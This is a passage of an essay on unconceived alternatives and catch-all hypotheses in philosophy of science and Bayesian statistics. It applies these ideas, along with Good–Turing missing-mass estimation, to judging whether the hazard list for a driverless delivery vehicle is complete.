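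Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks scientific communities have become better at thinking of alternatives, because they are now larger, better organised and better connected. Stanford, in a passage that Muntean quotes, grants that today's communities are almost certainly better than their predecessors at testing and applying theories, but argues that they are worse at conceiving fundamentally new ones. Both could be partly right. A safety team can likewise have excellent procedures for checking the hazards on its list but poor ones for finding hazards to add.

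Magnus still rejects the sweeping version of Stanford's argument, which holds that the evidence never favours current theories over unconceived ones. If somebody had proposed special relativity in 1785, it would have given practically the same results as classical mechanics, because everything physicists had measured moved so slowly. Magnus argues that even so, the evidence would not have supported the two theories equally, because by the standards of the time relativity would have been a far-fetched sceptical scenario.

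Stanford counts a theory as a serious alternative if scientists eventually accept it. Magnus replies that seriousness depends on what people know at the time. If people woke up outside a computer simulation, they would accept that they had been living in one, but that gives nobody a reason to take the idea seriously now.

He concludes that the argument works case by case. It counts against a conclusion reached by elimination when the people who drew it have no good reason to think they covered the serious options. He also doubts that case studies will ever yield a general percentage, because the situations are too varied. An assessor therefore cannot take a figure from Stanford's history and apply it to the vehicle. The engineers also cannot use the defence that works for the physicists of 1785, because leaves fell on that street every October and anybody with a friction meter could have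 measured how they affect grip.

In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi objects that Stanford did not draw his eight sequences at random, so they may be outliers, and a handful of outliers cannot support a claim about most theories. Mizrahi also disputes the heredity case. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on plant hybrids in 1865, three years before Darwin published pangenesis, so somebody had already conceived the beginnings of genetics. Stanford replies that the argument depends on whether the scientific community could survey the alternatives, and that an individual's failure to do so is evidence about the community. Mizrahi answers that one person's failure is weak evidence when the community has many members.

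The sampling objection seems to me decisive against any claim about how often scientists miss alternatives, though several important failures remain. Mendel's case is less damaging to Stanford. Mendel's report appeared in 1866, and other researchers rediscovered it only in 1900. In between, it did nothing to protect anyone else's elimination. Railway operators have long known that fallen leaves make rails slippery, but that knowledge was no use to the vehicle's engineers if nobody asked. (Omissions of this sort are at least cheap to repair.)

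In a second paper, *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi applies the same pattern to philosophy. Past philosophers failed to think of serious objections to their theories, so today's philosophers probably do too. Stanford's own position is a philosophical theory, so it probably faces such objections as well. Those who infer that successful theories are true have a similar problem. According to *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025), they typically rank the existing explanations of that success and discard the unlikely ones, which is again elimination from a list. An assessor who cannot think of anything missing from the engineers' list is in the same position, and should treat that failure as only weak evidence that the list is complete.

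### What makes an alternative relevant

Stanford's argument requires that past scientists missed relevant alternatives, but *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that he never defines "relevant". If a relevant alternative is one with a real chance of being true, most of his examples no longer count. Bad air does not cause the diseases in question, so earlier doctors missed nothing relevant by failing to think of it. In each sequence of theories, the only relevant omission is the theory that scientists accept today. The result is the same if a relevant alternative is one that today's scientists judge to have been plausible.

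If past scientists are the judges, Stanford has to show that they would have found the later theory plausible if somebody had proposed it without the evidence that later persuaded people. The best way to repair his argument is to treat the missed alternative as a package of the theory and the supporting assumptions that would have made it credible. According to the paper, this could work in some cases. But each case needs a detailed historical study, which a list of eight sequences does not supply.

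Most of this difficulty disappears when the argument is about road conditions, because the target failure rate determines which conditions are relevant, regardless of what anyone believed. Earlier discoveries also still count after later ones. If the engineers missed leaves last year and low sun this year, they have two relevant omissions on record, whereas a sequence of discarded theories leaves at most one. In this respect the historical argument suits hazards better than theories, provided that somebody keeps the record.

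### The cathedral problem

In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Samuel Ruhmkorff argues that past failures show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, not that any exist now. Someone assessing a list of hazards therefore needs to know about the place as well as the search method. A method that finds four out of five relevant conditions will miss about ten on streets with 50, but will probably miss none on a fenced test track with two.

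Karl Popper compared scientists to masons working on a cathedral, who know when they start that they will not see it finished. Similarly, scientists may already have exhausted the plausible alternatives to a theory, but the evidence for this may arrive only generations later. That evidence might consist of the theory's long stability despite vigorous attempts to find rivals, agreement between different fields, and reasons to think that someone would have found a good rival if one existed.

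In the meantime, if there is probably an unconceived theory as plausible as the best one available, scientists should give the catch-all about as much probability as the best theory, which then cannot rise above one half. Ruhmkorff tentatively allows people to be more optimistic or more pessimistic than that, partly because some researchers work better when they believe their theories. That tolerance seems harmless in genetics, but it is harder to extend to the vehicle's engineers, because their optimism puts pedestrians at risk. The engineers also get their evidence much sooner, within a few autumns.

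Ruhmkorff also questions whether we can tell where Stanford's argument applies. If people are bad at judging whether they have covered the alternatives, they are also bad at judging which eliminations are safe. Stanford suggests checking whether the range of possibilities seems well defined, but the scientists in his own cases thought they had covered theirs. He also suggests looking at the history of each field, though it is unclear why failures in nineteenth-century heredity should count against modern genetics, which works so differently.

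To Ruhmkorff, a third approach looks more promising, which is to find features of research that went together with missed alternatives in the past and distrust present work that shares them. Nobody has done this for Stanford's problem, but John Ioannidis explained the high failure rate of published medical findings in a similar way, by features of how researchers work, such as small samples and a bias towards publishing positive results. An assessor can do something like this on a small scale by asking how the engineers searched for hazardous conditions.

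Muntean offers a way to shrink the problem. If scientists require a theory to be consistent with those of neighbouring fields, the evidence for the neighbouring theories excludes some alternatives before anybody has thought of them. The laws of mechanics similarly narrow the possibilities for the vehicle. Anything lying on the road can cause a collision with somebody standing still only by changing the vehicle's speed, braking delay or deceleration, or by shortening the distance at which the sensors detect a person. The engineers can set a limit for each of these quantities and monitor it, which is much less work than listing every cause.

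### From theories to lists of conditions

Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* gives the best reason to think that Stanford's worry extends beyond theories. Rowbottom argues that scientists also fail to think of observations, models, experiments, instruments and methods, and that any of these failures can distort their judgement of a theory. Researchers could have run blind trials centuries before the first recorded one, in the late eighteenth century. Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth with a torsion balance long after Newton's death. Until people think of such a method or instrument, they lack the evidence it would produce.

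Rowbottom's example of the tides comes closest to a list of conditions. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that British scientists of the eighteenth century saw little point in studying them further. They were confident that the theory could account for the tides in any particular place. As Rowbottom points out, that confidence required them to have thought of every relevant type of variable, as well as to have the right values for known ones, such as the shape of the coast and the depth of the sea. They hadn't thought of every type. Kelvin waves, for example, were discovered considerably later.

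The vehicle's engineers made the same mistake on a smaller scale with their eight variables. They may also have lacked an instrument to measure grip before the vehicle braked hard. Without one, a vehicle that measures rain and temperature will not collect the observations that might have led them to think of the leaves.

Rowbottom also thinks the challenge needs no induction from past to present. He asks what justifies confidence that an unconceived alternative would not change one's assessment. This version avoids Mizrahi's sampling objection and puts the burden of proof on whoever claims completeness. But it doesn't help us judge how worried to be, and engineers have at least three reasons to be less worried than theorists.

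Safety claims may need only coarse categories. A biologist who wants the mechanism of heredity has to find the right one, while the proof for any friction down to 0.2 covers slippery surfaces that nobody has thought of. Such a category needs a number that holds for everything in it. Ruhmkorff gives an example of categories that are complete but uninformative: humans evolved in Africa only, elsewhere only, in both or not at all. These options are too general for a scientific comparison, and researchers now compare detailed hypotheses about how much different archaic populations contributed. "Slippery surfaces" would be just as uninformative without its friction value, and that value can be wrong. On an oil patch with a friction of 0.1, the vehicle needs about 10 metres to stop even from 15 km/h.

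Engineers also adapt earlier designs, so they inherit hazard lists that include what was learned from other people's accidents. The failure records of rockets and reactors are a better guide to how much this helps than the history of theories of heredity. An inherited list is least reliable when the new design removes something that the old one depended on but nobody wrote down. For example, drivers of delivery vans saw wet leaves and slowed down, so hazard lists may never have needed to include leaves, but the list for a driverless van does.

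The most important difference between engineering and science is that engineers can test the whole system. A vehicle that slides through a dummy has failed, even if nobody can explain why. A team can withdraw the vehicle without knowing what is wrong with it, whereas a scientific theory, according to *Evidence and Elimination*, can stay in place until somebody proposes a better one. This difference is one of degree, since Galton's experiments on rabbits also exposed a fault in a theory before he had an alternative.

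A test reveals an unlisted condition only if the condition occurs during the test and the test is severe enough to show its effect. Suppose the streets have wet leaves in one operating hour in 2,000, spread evenly over the year. A test of 500 hours then has a 78 per cent chance of never encountering them. In practice, wet leaves are seasonal, so a test that runs from May to July will almost certainly miss them. Even in October, a vehicle might pass if it only brakes gently during the test.

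### Questions for an assessor

Stanford's argument is strongest when the system is a new kind, it operates in an open environment, and a small team wrote the list and then tested the system against it. The argument is weak for a modest change to a familiar system in a closed environment, where physical limits cover whole classes of causes. Most projects fall between these two cases.

No assessor can demand that a team think of everything. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, suggests treating Stanford's problem as a question about what scientists' role obliges them to do. Engineers have similar obligations, and an assessor can check whether they met them without knowing what is missing. These questions about the search would help:

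1. What has this kind of search missed before? The team should be able to compare its earlier lists with the incidents that followed. A record of two omissions in ten projects is more reassuring than no record, because it shows that somebody looked.

2. Whom did the team ask outside its own circle? Street cleaners, cyclists and railway engineers could all have mentioned leaves. If everyone in the workshop had the same training, the number of people present means little.

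3. How hard has anyone looked since the last new entry? Some philosophers of physics treat a long and fruitless search as evidence that few alternatives remain. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) requires that scientists have looked intensely and for a considerable time, and *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) concedes that limited imagination could explain the same silence. The search has to be a real one. Working through all 6,561 combinations of the listed bands is no search for a ninth attribute, because the results would be the same with or without leaves on the streets.

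4. What did the previous design rely on that this one lacks? For the vehicle the answer starts with a driver, and the team should then list what drivers did without being told.

5. Which broad entries have a limit that someone has checked? A team can measure whether friction on the streets stays at 0.2 or better, but "other surfaces" gives it nothing to measure.

6. Could the tests have exposed a condition that was not on the list? They could if the team chose some streets, seasons and manoeuvres without consulting the list, and recorded deceleration and detection distance as well as whether the vehicle stopped. If the team took every test from the eight attributes, a perfect score is no evidence that eight are enough.

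## Giving the unlisted possibilities a probability

An assessor who gets good answers to questions about the search still does not know how much probability to leave for hazardous conditions the team missed. Bayes' theorem shows where that probability enters a calculation and why it is hard to supply.

Go back to the October accident, at a point when nobody has thought of leaves. The investigators want to know the main cause of the long stop. They have listed worn brakes (H₁) and an overloaded vehicle (H₂), and the catch-all hypothesis (Hc) is that the main cause was something else. Their evidence E is that the vehicle took between 7.8 and 8.0 metres to stop. With n hypotheses on the list, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of any one of them in the light of E as

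P(Hᵢ|E) = P(Hᵢ)P(E|Hᵢ) / [P(H₁)P(E|H₁) + … + P(Hₙ)P(E|Hₙ) + P(Hc)P(E|Hc)]

The left-hand side is the posterior of Hᵢ. On the right, P(Hᵢ) is its prior, the probability of Hᵢ before the evidence, and P(E|Hᵢ) is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if Hᵢ is true. The last term contains P(E|Hc), the probability of the evidence if nothing on the list is true. Unless the prior of the catch-all is zero, we can't calculate any of the posteriors without P(E|Hc), however much we know about the listed hypotheses.

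Suppose the investigators start with priors of 0.6 for worn brakes, 0.3 for overloading and 0.1 for the catch-all. Worn brakes would have put the stopping distance in that 20-centimetre range with probability 0.02, and overloading with probability 0.001. If x stands for P(E|Hc), the posterior of worn brakes is

P(H₁|E) = 0.012 / (0.0123 + 0.1x)

| P(E given the catch-all) | Worn brakes | Overloading | Catch-all |
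|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.968 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 | 0.839 | 0.021 | 0.140 |
| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.009 | 0.619 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.003 | 0.890 |

Worn brakes are 40 times as probable as overloading in every row, but they are almost certainly the cause in the top row and probably not the cause in the bottom two.

More evidence of the same kind can rank the listed hypotheses more decisively without showing that any of them is probable. Suppose the investigators make a second, independent finding with the same likelihoods as the first, and x is 0.2 both times. Worn brakes now lead overloading by 800 to 1, but their probability has dropped from 0.37 to 0.06.

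The operator has to decide whether new brakes would make the vehicle fit to return to the street. To be 90 per cent sure that worn brakes were to blame, it needs x to be about 0.01 or less, which means that the unlisted causes, taken together, must make this stopping distance at most half as likely as worn brakes do. It is hard to see how the investigators could know that.

### The missing likelihood

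The catch-all is a bundle of hypotheses, and its likelihood is an average over the bundle. If U₁, U₂ and so on are the unlisted causes, then

P(E|Hc) = P(U₁|Hc)P(E|U₁) + P(U₂|Hc)P(E|U₂) + …

Wet leaves with a friction of 0.2 would make a stop of about 7.9 metres nearly certain. If leaves account for 1 per cent of the catch-all's probability, they add about 0.01 to x, and if they account for half, they add about 0.5. To find these weights, the investigators would have to list the causes they have not listed. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon draws the same conclusion about theories in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990). He points out that the catch-all contains undiscovered theories that imply the evidence outright, but that this does not determine the likelihood of the catch-all as a whole, which we could estimate only by guessing the future history of science.

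Statisticians had argued about this a generation earlier. *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015) reprints part of a discussion published in 1962, in which George Barnard told Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is likely to be particularly vague, but thought that "something else" itself is usually very improbable. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", but got no figure.

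Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, thought Barnard's concern was unimportant. In his view, a posterior probability is conditional on one of the suggested hypotheses being true. His prior for all the others together might be some ε, and he did not care what it was as long as it was not one. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance," since ε usually stands for a small number.

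Lindley's reading is consistent and widely used. Some Bayesian bounds on the harm an AI system could do also hold only if the true theory is on the list. The reading causes problems when someone acts on the result. Suppose one inquiry considers two possible causes and another considers ten, and both report a 90 per cent probability of worn brakes. Barnard argued that the two inquiries leave out different possibilities, so there is no reason to treat their figures alike. Lindley said he would bet at the stated odds in either case, and Barnard answered that this makes sense only for someone who knows that the true cause is on the list. Egon Pearson said that people usually start out knowing that the probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

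### Holding something back

Shimony's tempering condition rules out prior probabilities near zero for seriously proposed hypotheses. But Salmon reports that Shimony also thought these priors should be fairly low, because experience shows that science is difficult and frustrating. That leaves a fairly high prior for the catch-all hypothesis.

Savage would have called the reserve, meaning the prior probability of the catch-all, very small. Its size matters a good deal. With x at 0.02, a reserve of 0.1 gives worn brakes a posterior of 0.84. If the reserve rises to 0.5 and worn brakes remain twice as probable as overloading before the evidence, the posterior falls to 0.40.

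Shimony advised against assigning a number to the catch-all, and he put no figure on "fairly high". In a passage quoted by de Canson (2024) in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, he confines the calculation to a "local" universe of discourse, set up separately for each investigation. His reserve seems to be more a reason for modesty about the listed hypotheses than a number to use in the calculation. It would stop the investigators from giving worn brakes a starting probability of 0.95, but they could not use it to decide whether 0.6 is modest enough, and they still could not update it when evidence arrives.

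Shimony saw that one can reserve too much probability for unlisted possibilities. In his reply to a critic, he warns that if suspicion of possible but unspecified biases were enough to undermine every check of a hypothesis, scepticism would block inquiry. An operator who reasoned this way could never put a vehicle back on the street. Shimony would trust a judgement more once serious investigators have looked for sources of bias and found none, because a large proportion of such judgements have turned out well in the past. This is a sensible reason for a smaller reserve, and somebody could check whether the same is true of accident inquiries.

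### Comparing only what is on the list

Salmon proposes to avoid the catch-all by never asking how probable a single theory is. Dividing one posterior by another makes the denominators cancel:

P(H₁|E)/P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁)/P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁)/P(E|H₂)]

For worn brakes and overloading this is 2 × 20 = 40, regardless of x. Salmon's rule is to switch to a rival theory when its advantage in likelihood outweighs its disadvantage in prior probability. He thinks this is how scientists choose between theories in a mature science.

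Sometimes a comparison is enough for a decision. If the mechanic has time for only one job, 40 to 1 is an excellent reason to check the brakes before the load. But the operator can also keep the vehicle off the street, which is the right choice if the cause was neither. To weigh that option, the operator needs the probability that the cause is not on the list, which Salmon's ratio leaves out. Rowbottom makes a similar complaint about theories, that doing better than the known rivals has no obvious connection with being near the truth.

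Salmon himself gives an awkward example. In 1831 David Brewster reported on the dark lines that appear in the spectrum of sunlight after it passes through certain gases. Neither the wave theory of light nor the particle theory, which Brewster preferred, explained why a gas would block light of one precise wavelength but let through light on either side of it. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". Lines of this kind later played a major role in the overthrow of classical physics. In 1831, the ratio of the two theories' likelihoods would have been no help, because both likelihoods were very low.

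Low likelihoods under every listed hypothesis can indicate that one is missing, but only if the result is compared with what each hypothesis would normally produce. Without that comparison, Brewster's lines would have suggested a missing hypothesis, but so would any sufficiently precise measurement. If the investigators had recorded the stopping distance to the nearest millimetre, its probability would have been tiny under every hypothesis, including the true one.

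### Many numbers in place of one

Someone who cannot justify a single probability might still be able to justify a range. *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* describes the natural way to calculate with a range, which is to take a set of probability functions and apply Bayes' theorem to each one separately, producing a set of posteriors.

Suppose the investigators allow any reserve from 0.05 to 0.3 and any value of x, and keep worn brakes twice as probable as overloading. Before they look at the stopping distance, the probability of worn brakes lies between 0.47 and 0.63. Afterwards it lies between 0.03 and 0.98. The measurement is precise and favours worn brakes over overloading by a factor of 20, yet the investigators are less sure that worn brakes were the cause than they were before.

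Even if they agree on a reserve of exactly 0.1, the probability of worn brakes can still be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.98. Limiting the likelihood x narrows the range more. If they can argue that x is at most 0.05, the probability of worn brakes is at least 0.38 for any reserve from 0.05 to 0.3. So it may be more useful to study how unlisted causes would show up in the data than to estimate how many there are.

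An interval from 0.38 to 0.98 reflects the uncertainty, but it contains the operator's 90 per cent threshold. The operator therefore needs another rule for deciding, such as acting on the least favourable member of the set. Under that rule, the vehicle stays in the depot whenever someone can defend including a member below the threshold, so the dispute about what to include returns.

Wenmackers and Romeijn go further and leave both the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all as symbols, partly to make room for their rules for adding new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, find it unclear what such symbols mean. If the prior reserved for the catch-all is a definite but unknown number, it limits the prior a new hypothesis can take from it. For example, the leaves hypothesis could not start at 0.2 if the reserve was 0.1. If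 there is no definite number, it is unclear whether anything limits the new hypothesis's prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn also offer a version that makes no statement about the catch-all and conditions everything on the current list. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider this closer to what statisticians do, which is to calculate within a model without committing to its truth. But this version doesn't specify how probable a hypothesis is without assuming the list, and the operator was asking for a probability of that kind.

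### Giving up on probability

Probability may be the wrong measure. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought so, and Derbyshire (2026) recommends Shackle's alternative to risk analysts in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*. Risk analysts have known about the problem of unlisted scenarios since at least 1981, when Stan Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who trusts no risk analysis because he worries about the scenarios its makers haven't thought of. They suggested adding a category of "other" scenarios, but acknowledged that this left open what probability to give it. Shackle had proposed much the same category in the 1950s, calling it the "residual hypothesis", but he considered it an "insidious fallacy" to think that the residual solves the problem by itself.

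His objection was to additivity. Probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must add up to 1, so a new possibility has to take its share from something else. If the residual holds too little, the analyst must cut the probability of scenarios already on the list, and a serious one may then slip out of sight. Derbyshire borrows an example in which someone draws balls from an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones, and then draws a yellow one. Since yellow had a prior of zero, no amount of updating can raise it, and she has to start again with a new set of possibilities. (A positive reserve would have spared her the zero, though she would still have had to choose its size.)

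Shackle proposed measuring disbelief by asking decision-makers how surprised they would be if each outcome happened, given how they see the world now. The scale runs from zero, for outcomes that seem perfectly possible, to a maximum such as 10, for astonishment. The ratings need not add up to a fixed total. The investigators might give worn brakes 0, overloading 4 and the residual 1. If someone then suggests leaves, and everyone agrees that they would be no surprise, leaves get 0 and the other ratings stay the same.

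People then choose between actions by looking at two "focus outcomes" for each, the strikingly good one and the strikingly bad one. How striking an outcome is depends on both its value and its potential surprise. For running the vehicle at full speed, the two outcomes might be years of punctual deliveries and a child badly hurt on a surface nobody foresaw.

That is a good way to get people to imagine things. Derbyshire emphasizes this, along with Shackle's idea that some decisions create possibilities that did not exist before. For example, children who learn that the vehicle always stops may start jumping out in front of it, and no survey of the streets before the vehicle arrived could have found this behavior.

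Degree of surprise loses too much information to be a good measure of risk. An experienced engineer would not be very surprised by an unlisted condition, so the residual would get a surprise score near zero for almost every system. Two lists whose unlisted risks differ by a factor of a thousand could easily receive the same score. A degree of surprise also can't be compared with a target failure rate. Derbyshire accepts that an outcome that arrests one person's attention may not arrest another's, which makes the measure a poor basis for approving a vehicle that affects other people.

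By contrast, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* that probability cannot supply a number for failure modes that nobody has discovered, even though they regard it as the only viable theory of uncertainty. Their example is a reactor trip at the South Texas Project on 18 December 1995. Three of the reactor's 57 control rods stopped about six steps (each less than half an inch) above the bottom of the core, although the rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators traced the fault to fuel assemblies that had become prone to buckling after exposure to radiation. The trip that exposed the fault was also a surprise, since it began with a pinched wire that maintenance work had damaged. No harm followed, because the design had enough margin to keep the reactor shut down with the rods slightly out.

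Wortman and Kee state the argument mathematically. Fₜ is everything the engineers know at time t, and T is the moment when an initiating event reveals an unknown failure mode. A quantity is measurable with respect to Fₜ if that information determines its value. T is not measurable, because nobody can watch for a failure mode they cannot describe. They infer that the probability of the protection failing at T, given Fₜ, is not well defined.

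That inference is a mistake. There is a probability of rain tomorrow given today's information, even though that information does not settle whether it will rain. Such conditional probabilities exist for every event in the full probability space, and Wortman and Kee themselves place T in that space. The engineers cannot calculate the number from a model of the failure mode because they have no such model. This is a limit on their knowledge, which other kinds of evidence could reduce.

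They could also use a broader event. Someone who had never thought of fuel assemblies buckling after irradiation could still consider the event "some rods stop short, for whatever reason", and an operator can count how often it happens. Wortman and Kee note that the functional failures in a risk assessment are collections of failure modes, including unexpected ones. Rare failures will give the operator few occurrences to count, and the count is little help in estimating the probability of a fault that has not yet had time to appear.

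They advise engineers to rely on safety margin and on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. This is good advice for the vehicle. At 12 km/h it stops within 3.8 metres on wet leaves, but it would need 6.7 metres on an oil patch with a friction coefficient of 0.1. A cautious engineer might therefore choose 10 km/h, which reduces the stopping distance on oil to 4.8 metres. At that speed the vehicle would still need 8.7 metres on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05. Somebody has to decide which surfaces are too unlikely to be worth slowing down for. An engineer who refuses to state a probability still makes that judgement, and makes it harder for anyone else to examine.

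### Are catch-all hypotheses defective?

Most of these retreats come from the belief that a catch-all is not a proper hypothesis. As de Canson reconstructs the reasoning, the catch-all is unintelligible because it has no content of its own, so nobody can tell how the evidence bears on it or find a principled way to give it a probability. On this view, a theory of rational belief should do without it.

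She thinks each step fails. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. The friend who gave it loves experimental literature, so the recipient has good reason to expect something that is neither. One can know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Physicists who expect today's theories to be replaced by something no one has formulated are in a similar position.

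Unintelligibility is also hard to define. If it means that people cannot list every case that would make the hypothesis true, then "novel" is unintelligible too. If it means that they could not recognise such a case, then "neither a novel nor poems" is easily intelligible. Many ordinary hypotheses are also obscure to the people who consider them. A layperson told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither, and can hardly say which is more probable. If difficulty in assigning a probability were a reason to exclude a hypothesis, Bayesians would have to stop reasoning about much of what interests them.

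De Canson then argues that the catch-all cannot be left out, because a probability function that covers a proposition must also cover its negation. The recipient who gives 0.7 to "novel or poems" has given 0.3 to "neither", and the investigators who give 0.9 to their two causes have given 0.1 to everything else, whether or not they write it down. A recipient who later thinks of short stories divides "neither" into short stories and the rest. On this view, which De Canson calls the refinement view, discovering a new alternative is the same kind of change as learning that poems can be in verse or prose, because in both cases a person becomes able to distinguish cases within a possibility that was already there.

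This is a convincing defence of assigning the catch-all a probability. It also rules out the common evasion of quoting absolute probabilities for the listed causes while declining to discuss the remainder. But it leaves most of the practical difficulty in place. Her recipient can form an opinion because of what she knows about her friend, whereas the investigators have no comparable knowledge to draw on and need a likelihood as well as a prior.

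The investigators can try to include a catch-all for unlisted causes of a long stop. Suppose they assume that these causes spread the stopping distance evenly between 6 and 12 metres. The chance of the distance falling in one particular 20-centimetre range is then 0.2/6, or about 0.033, and the probability of worn brakes is 0.77. This calculation is valid, but if they raise the upper limit to 26 metres, the chance falls to 0.01 and the probability of worn brakes rises to 0.90, which is high enough to return the vehicle to service. Assuming a wider range for the unlisted causes has made the known cause look more probable. The investigators could tell which range is more accurate from records of other long stops whose cause was not on their first list. Without such records, they are guessing at the range.

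### Why the axioms fix no size

Probability theory requires the priors of the listed causes and the catch-all to add up to 1. The catch-all's prior can be one in a billion or 0.99 and still meet that requirement. Savage and Shimony disagreed about how large the catch-all's prior should be, but neither made a mathematical error.

Neither of two extra principles settles how much probability to give the catch-all. The first is Lindley's Cromwell's rule, which, as Wenmackers and Romeijn state it, reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths. It rules out giving the catch-all a probability of zero but allows one in a billion. The second principle gives every entry the same probability, including the catch-all. With two listed causes, the catch-all gets a third. But if a colleague divides worn brakes into front and rear, it gets a quarter, although nobody has learned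 anything about brakes or about what is missing.

More evidence may not settle a disagreement about how probable the catch-all is. Bayesians often reassure people that disagreement about priors fades as data accumulate, but Salmon points out that this depends on agreement about the likelihoods. Two investigators who initially give the catch-all probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 will converge if they agree on how probable each finding would be under the catch-all. If one thinks the findings are typical of unlisted causes and the other thinks they are very untypical, the same data can move them further apart.

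Sterkenburg and de Heide cite a line of results, going back to Hilary Putnam in 1963, according to which no Bayesian prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. These results imply that no list can be made long enough to leave nothing out. Anyone who picks a prior makes restrictive assumptions about the world, and conditioning on data will not by itself correct them if they are wrong.

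The size of the reserve therefore has to come from facts about lists and the people who write them. An operator might reserve a probability of 0.1 because one in ten of its earlier inquiries began without the true cause on the list. Others can dispute that reason, for example by arguing that the earlier vehicles were simpler or that the count omits inquiries that never found the true cause.

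## Estimating unseen conditions from operating data

For one of the four quantities, the encounter rate, an operator's own log is a better guide than a count of past inquiries, because it records how often the vehicle still meets conditions that are new to it. The standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) requires developers of automated vehicles to produce a similar figure. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), they must judge whether the chance of meeting an unknown and hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", and the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

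Suppose ten of the delivery vehicles work eight hours a day from February to early June and log 10,000 hours. Software uses the recorded attributes of each hour to assign it to one condition type, such as "asphalt, light rain, dusk, full load". Sixty types have appeared, 15 of them only once. The operator wants to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next hour will be of a type not yet in the log.

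### The Good–Turing estimate

Nobody can add up the probabilities of the absent types directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate their total while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Take one hour out of the log and treat it as an hour that has yet to happen. Given the other 9,999 hours, it would be of a new type only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, in other words if the type occurred exactly once. Fifteen of the 10,000 hours meet this condition. An hour picked at random from the log would therefore have been new with probability 15/10,000, or 0.0015, and this is the estimate for the next hour. If f₁ types occur once in n hours, the missing mass M is roughly

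M ≈ f₁/n

Algebra gives the same result. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n hours with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate, Σp(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The same type is absent from the first n − 1 hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average missing mass after n − 1 hours is also Σp(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate is therefore exactly right, on average, for a log one hour shorter. For the full log, the average estimate differs from the average missing mass by at most 1/n, which is 0.0001 here.

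The formula needs no assumption about how many types exist or how common each one is, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) points out. It does assume that each hour is an independent draw from the same distribution.

At 0.0015 per hour, the fleet should meet a new type about once every 670 hours. This equals the encounter rate for unlisted conditions only if the engineers' list consists of the types in the log. A combination of rain, gradient and payload that no vehicle has met may already be on the list, as one of the 6,561 combinations that the engineers' program has checked.

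### How far off the estimate can be

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) showed in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that the formula's mean squared error in the worst case is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 10,000 hours, the square root of this is about 0.008, five times the estimate. Another formula would not help much, because every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 0.25/n, whose square root for the same 10,000 hours is 0.005.

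The least favourable case looks nothing like the vehicle's log, however. The error comes close to the maximum when there are slightly more types than hours, all equally common. A log from such streets would contain over 4,000 types that occurred once, and this one has 15. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula for the error that depends on the counts. With f₂ for the number of types that occur twice, the mean squared error is approximately

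(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

If five types occurred twice, the typical error is 0.0005, about a third of the estimate. This figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the observed counts as if they were the average counts. An older bound is guaranteed for any distribution, but it is useless at this sample size because, with 95 per cent confidence, it allows the estimate to be wrong by as much as 0.79.

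An operator might prefer a relative guarantee, such as an estimate within 10 per cent of the true missing mass given enough hours. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no formula can guarantee every desired level of relative precision for all distributions. In their construction, the types become rarer very quickly. Two slightly different distributions can then produce the same log, and therefore the same estimate, even though one has 7/5 the missing mass of the other. An operator could tolerate an error of that size, but greater precision requires an assumption about how rare conditions are distributed. If conditions follow a power law, with a long tail of rare types, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks as the log grows.

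If every type in the log had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, though the missing mass might not be. A condition that occurs in one hour in 20,000 has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in a 10,000-hour log, so the absence of single occurrences does little to rule out a single such condition. It is good evidence that there are not many, because if there were 20, about six should have appeared exactly once, and the chance that none did is below 1 in 1,000.

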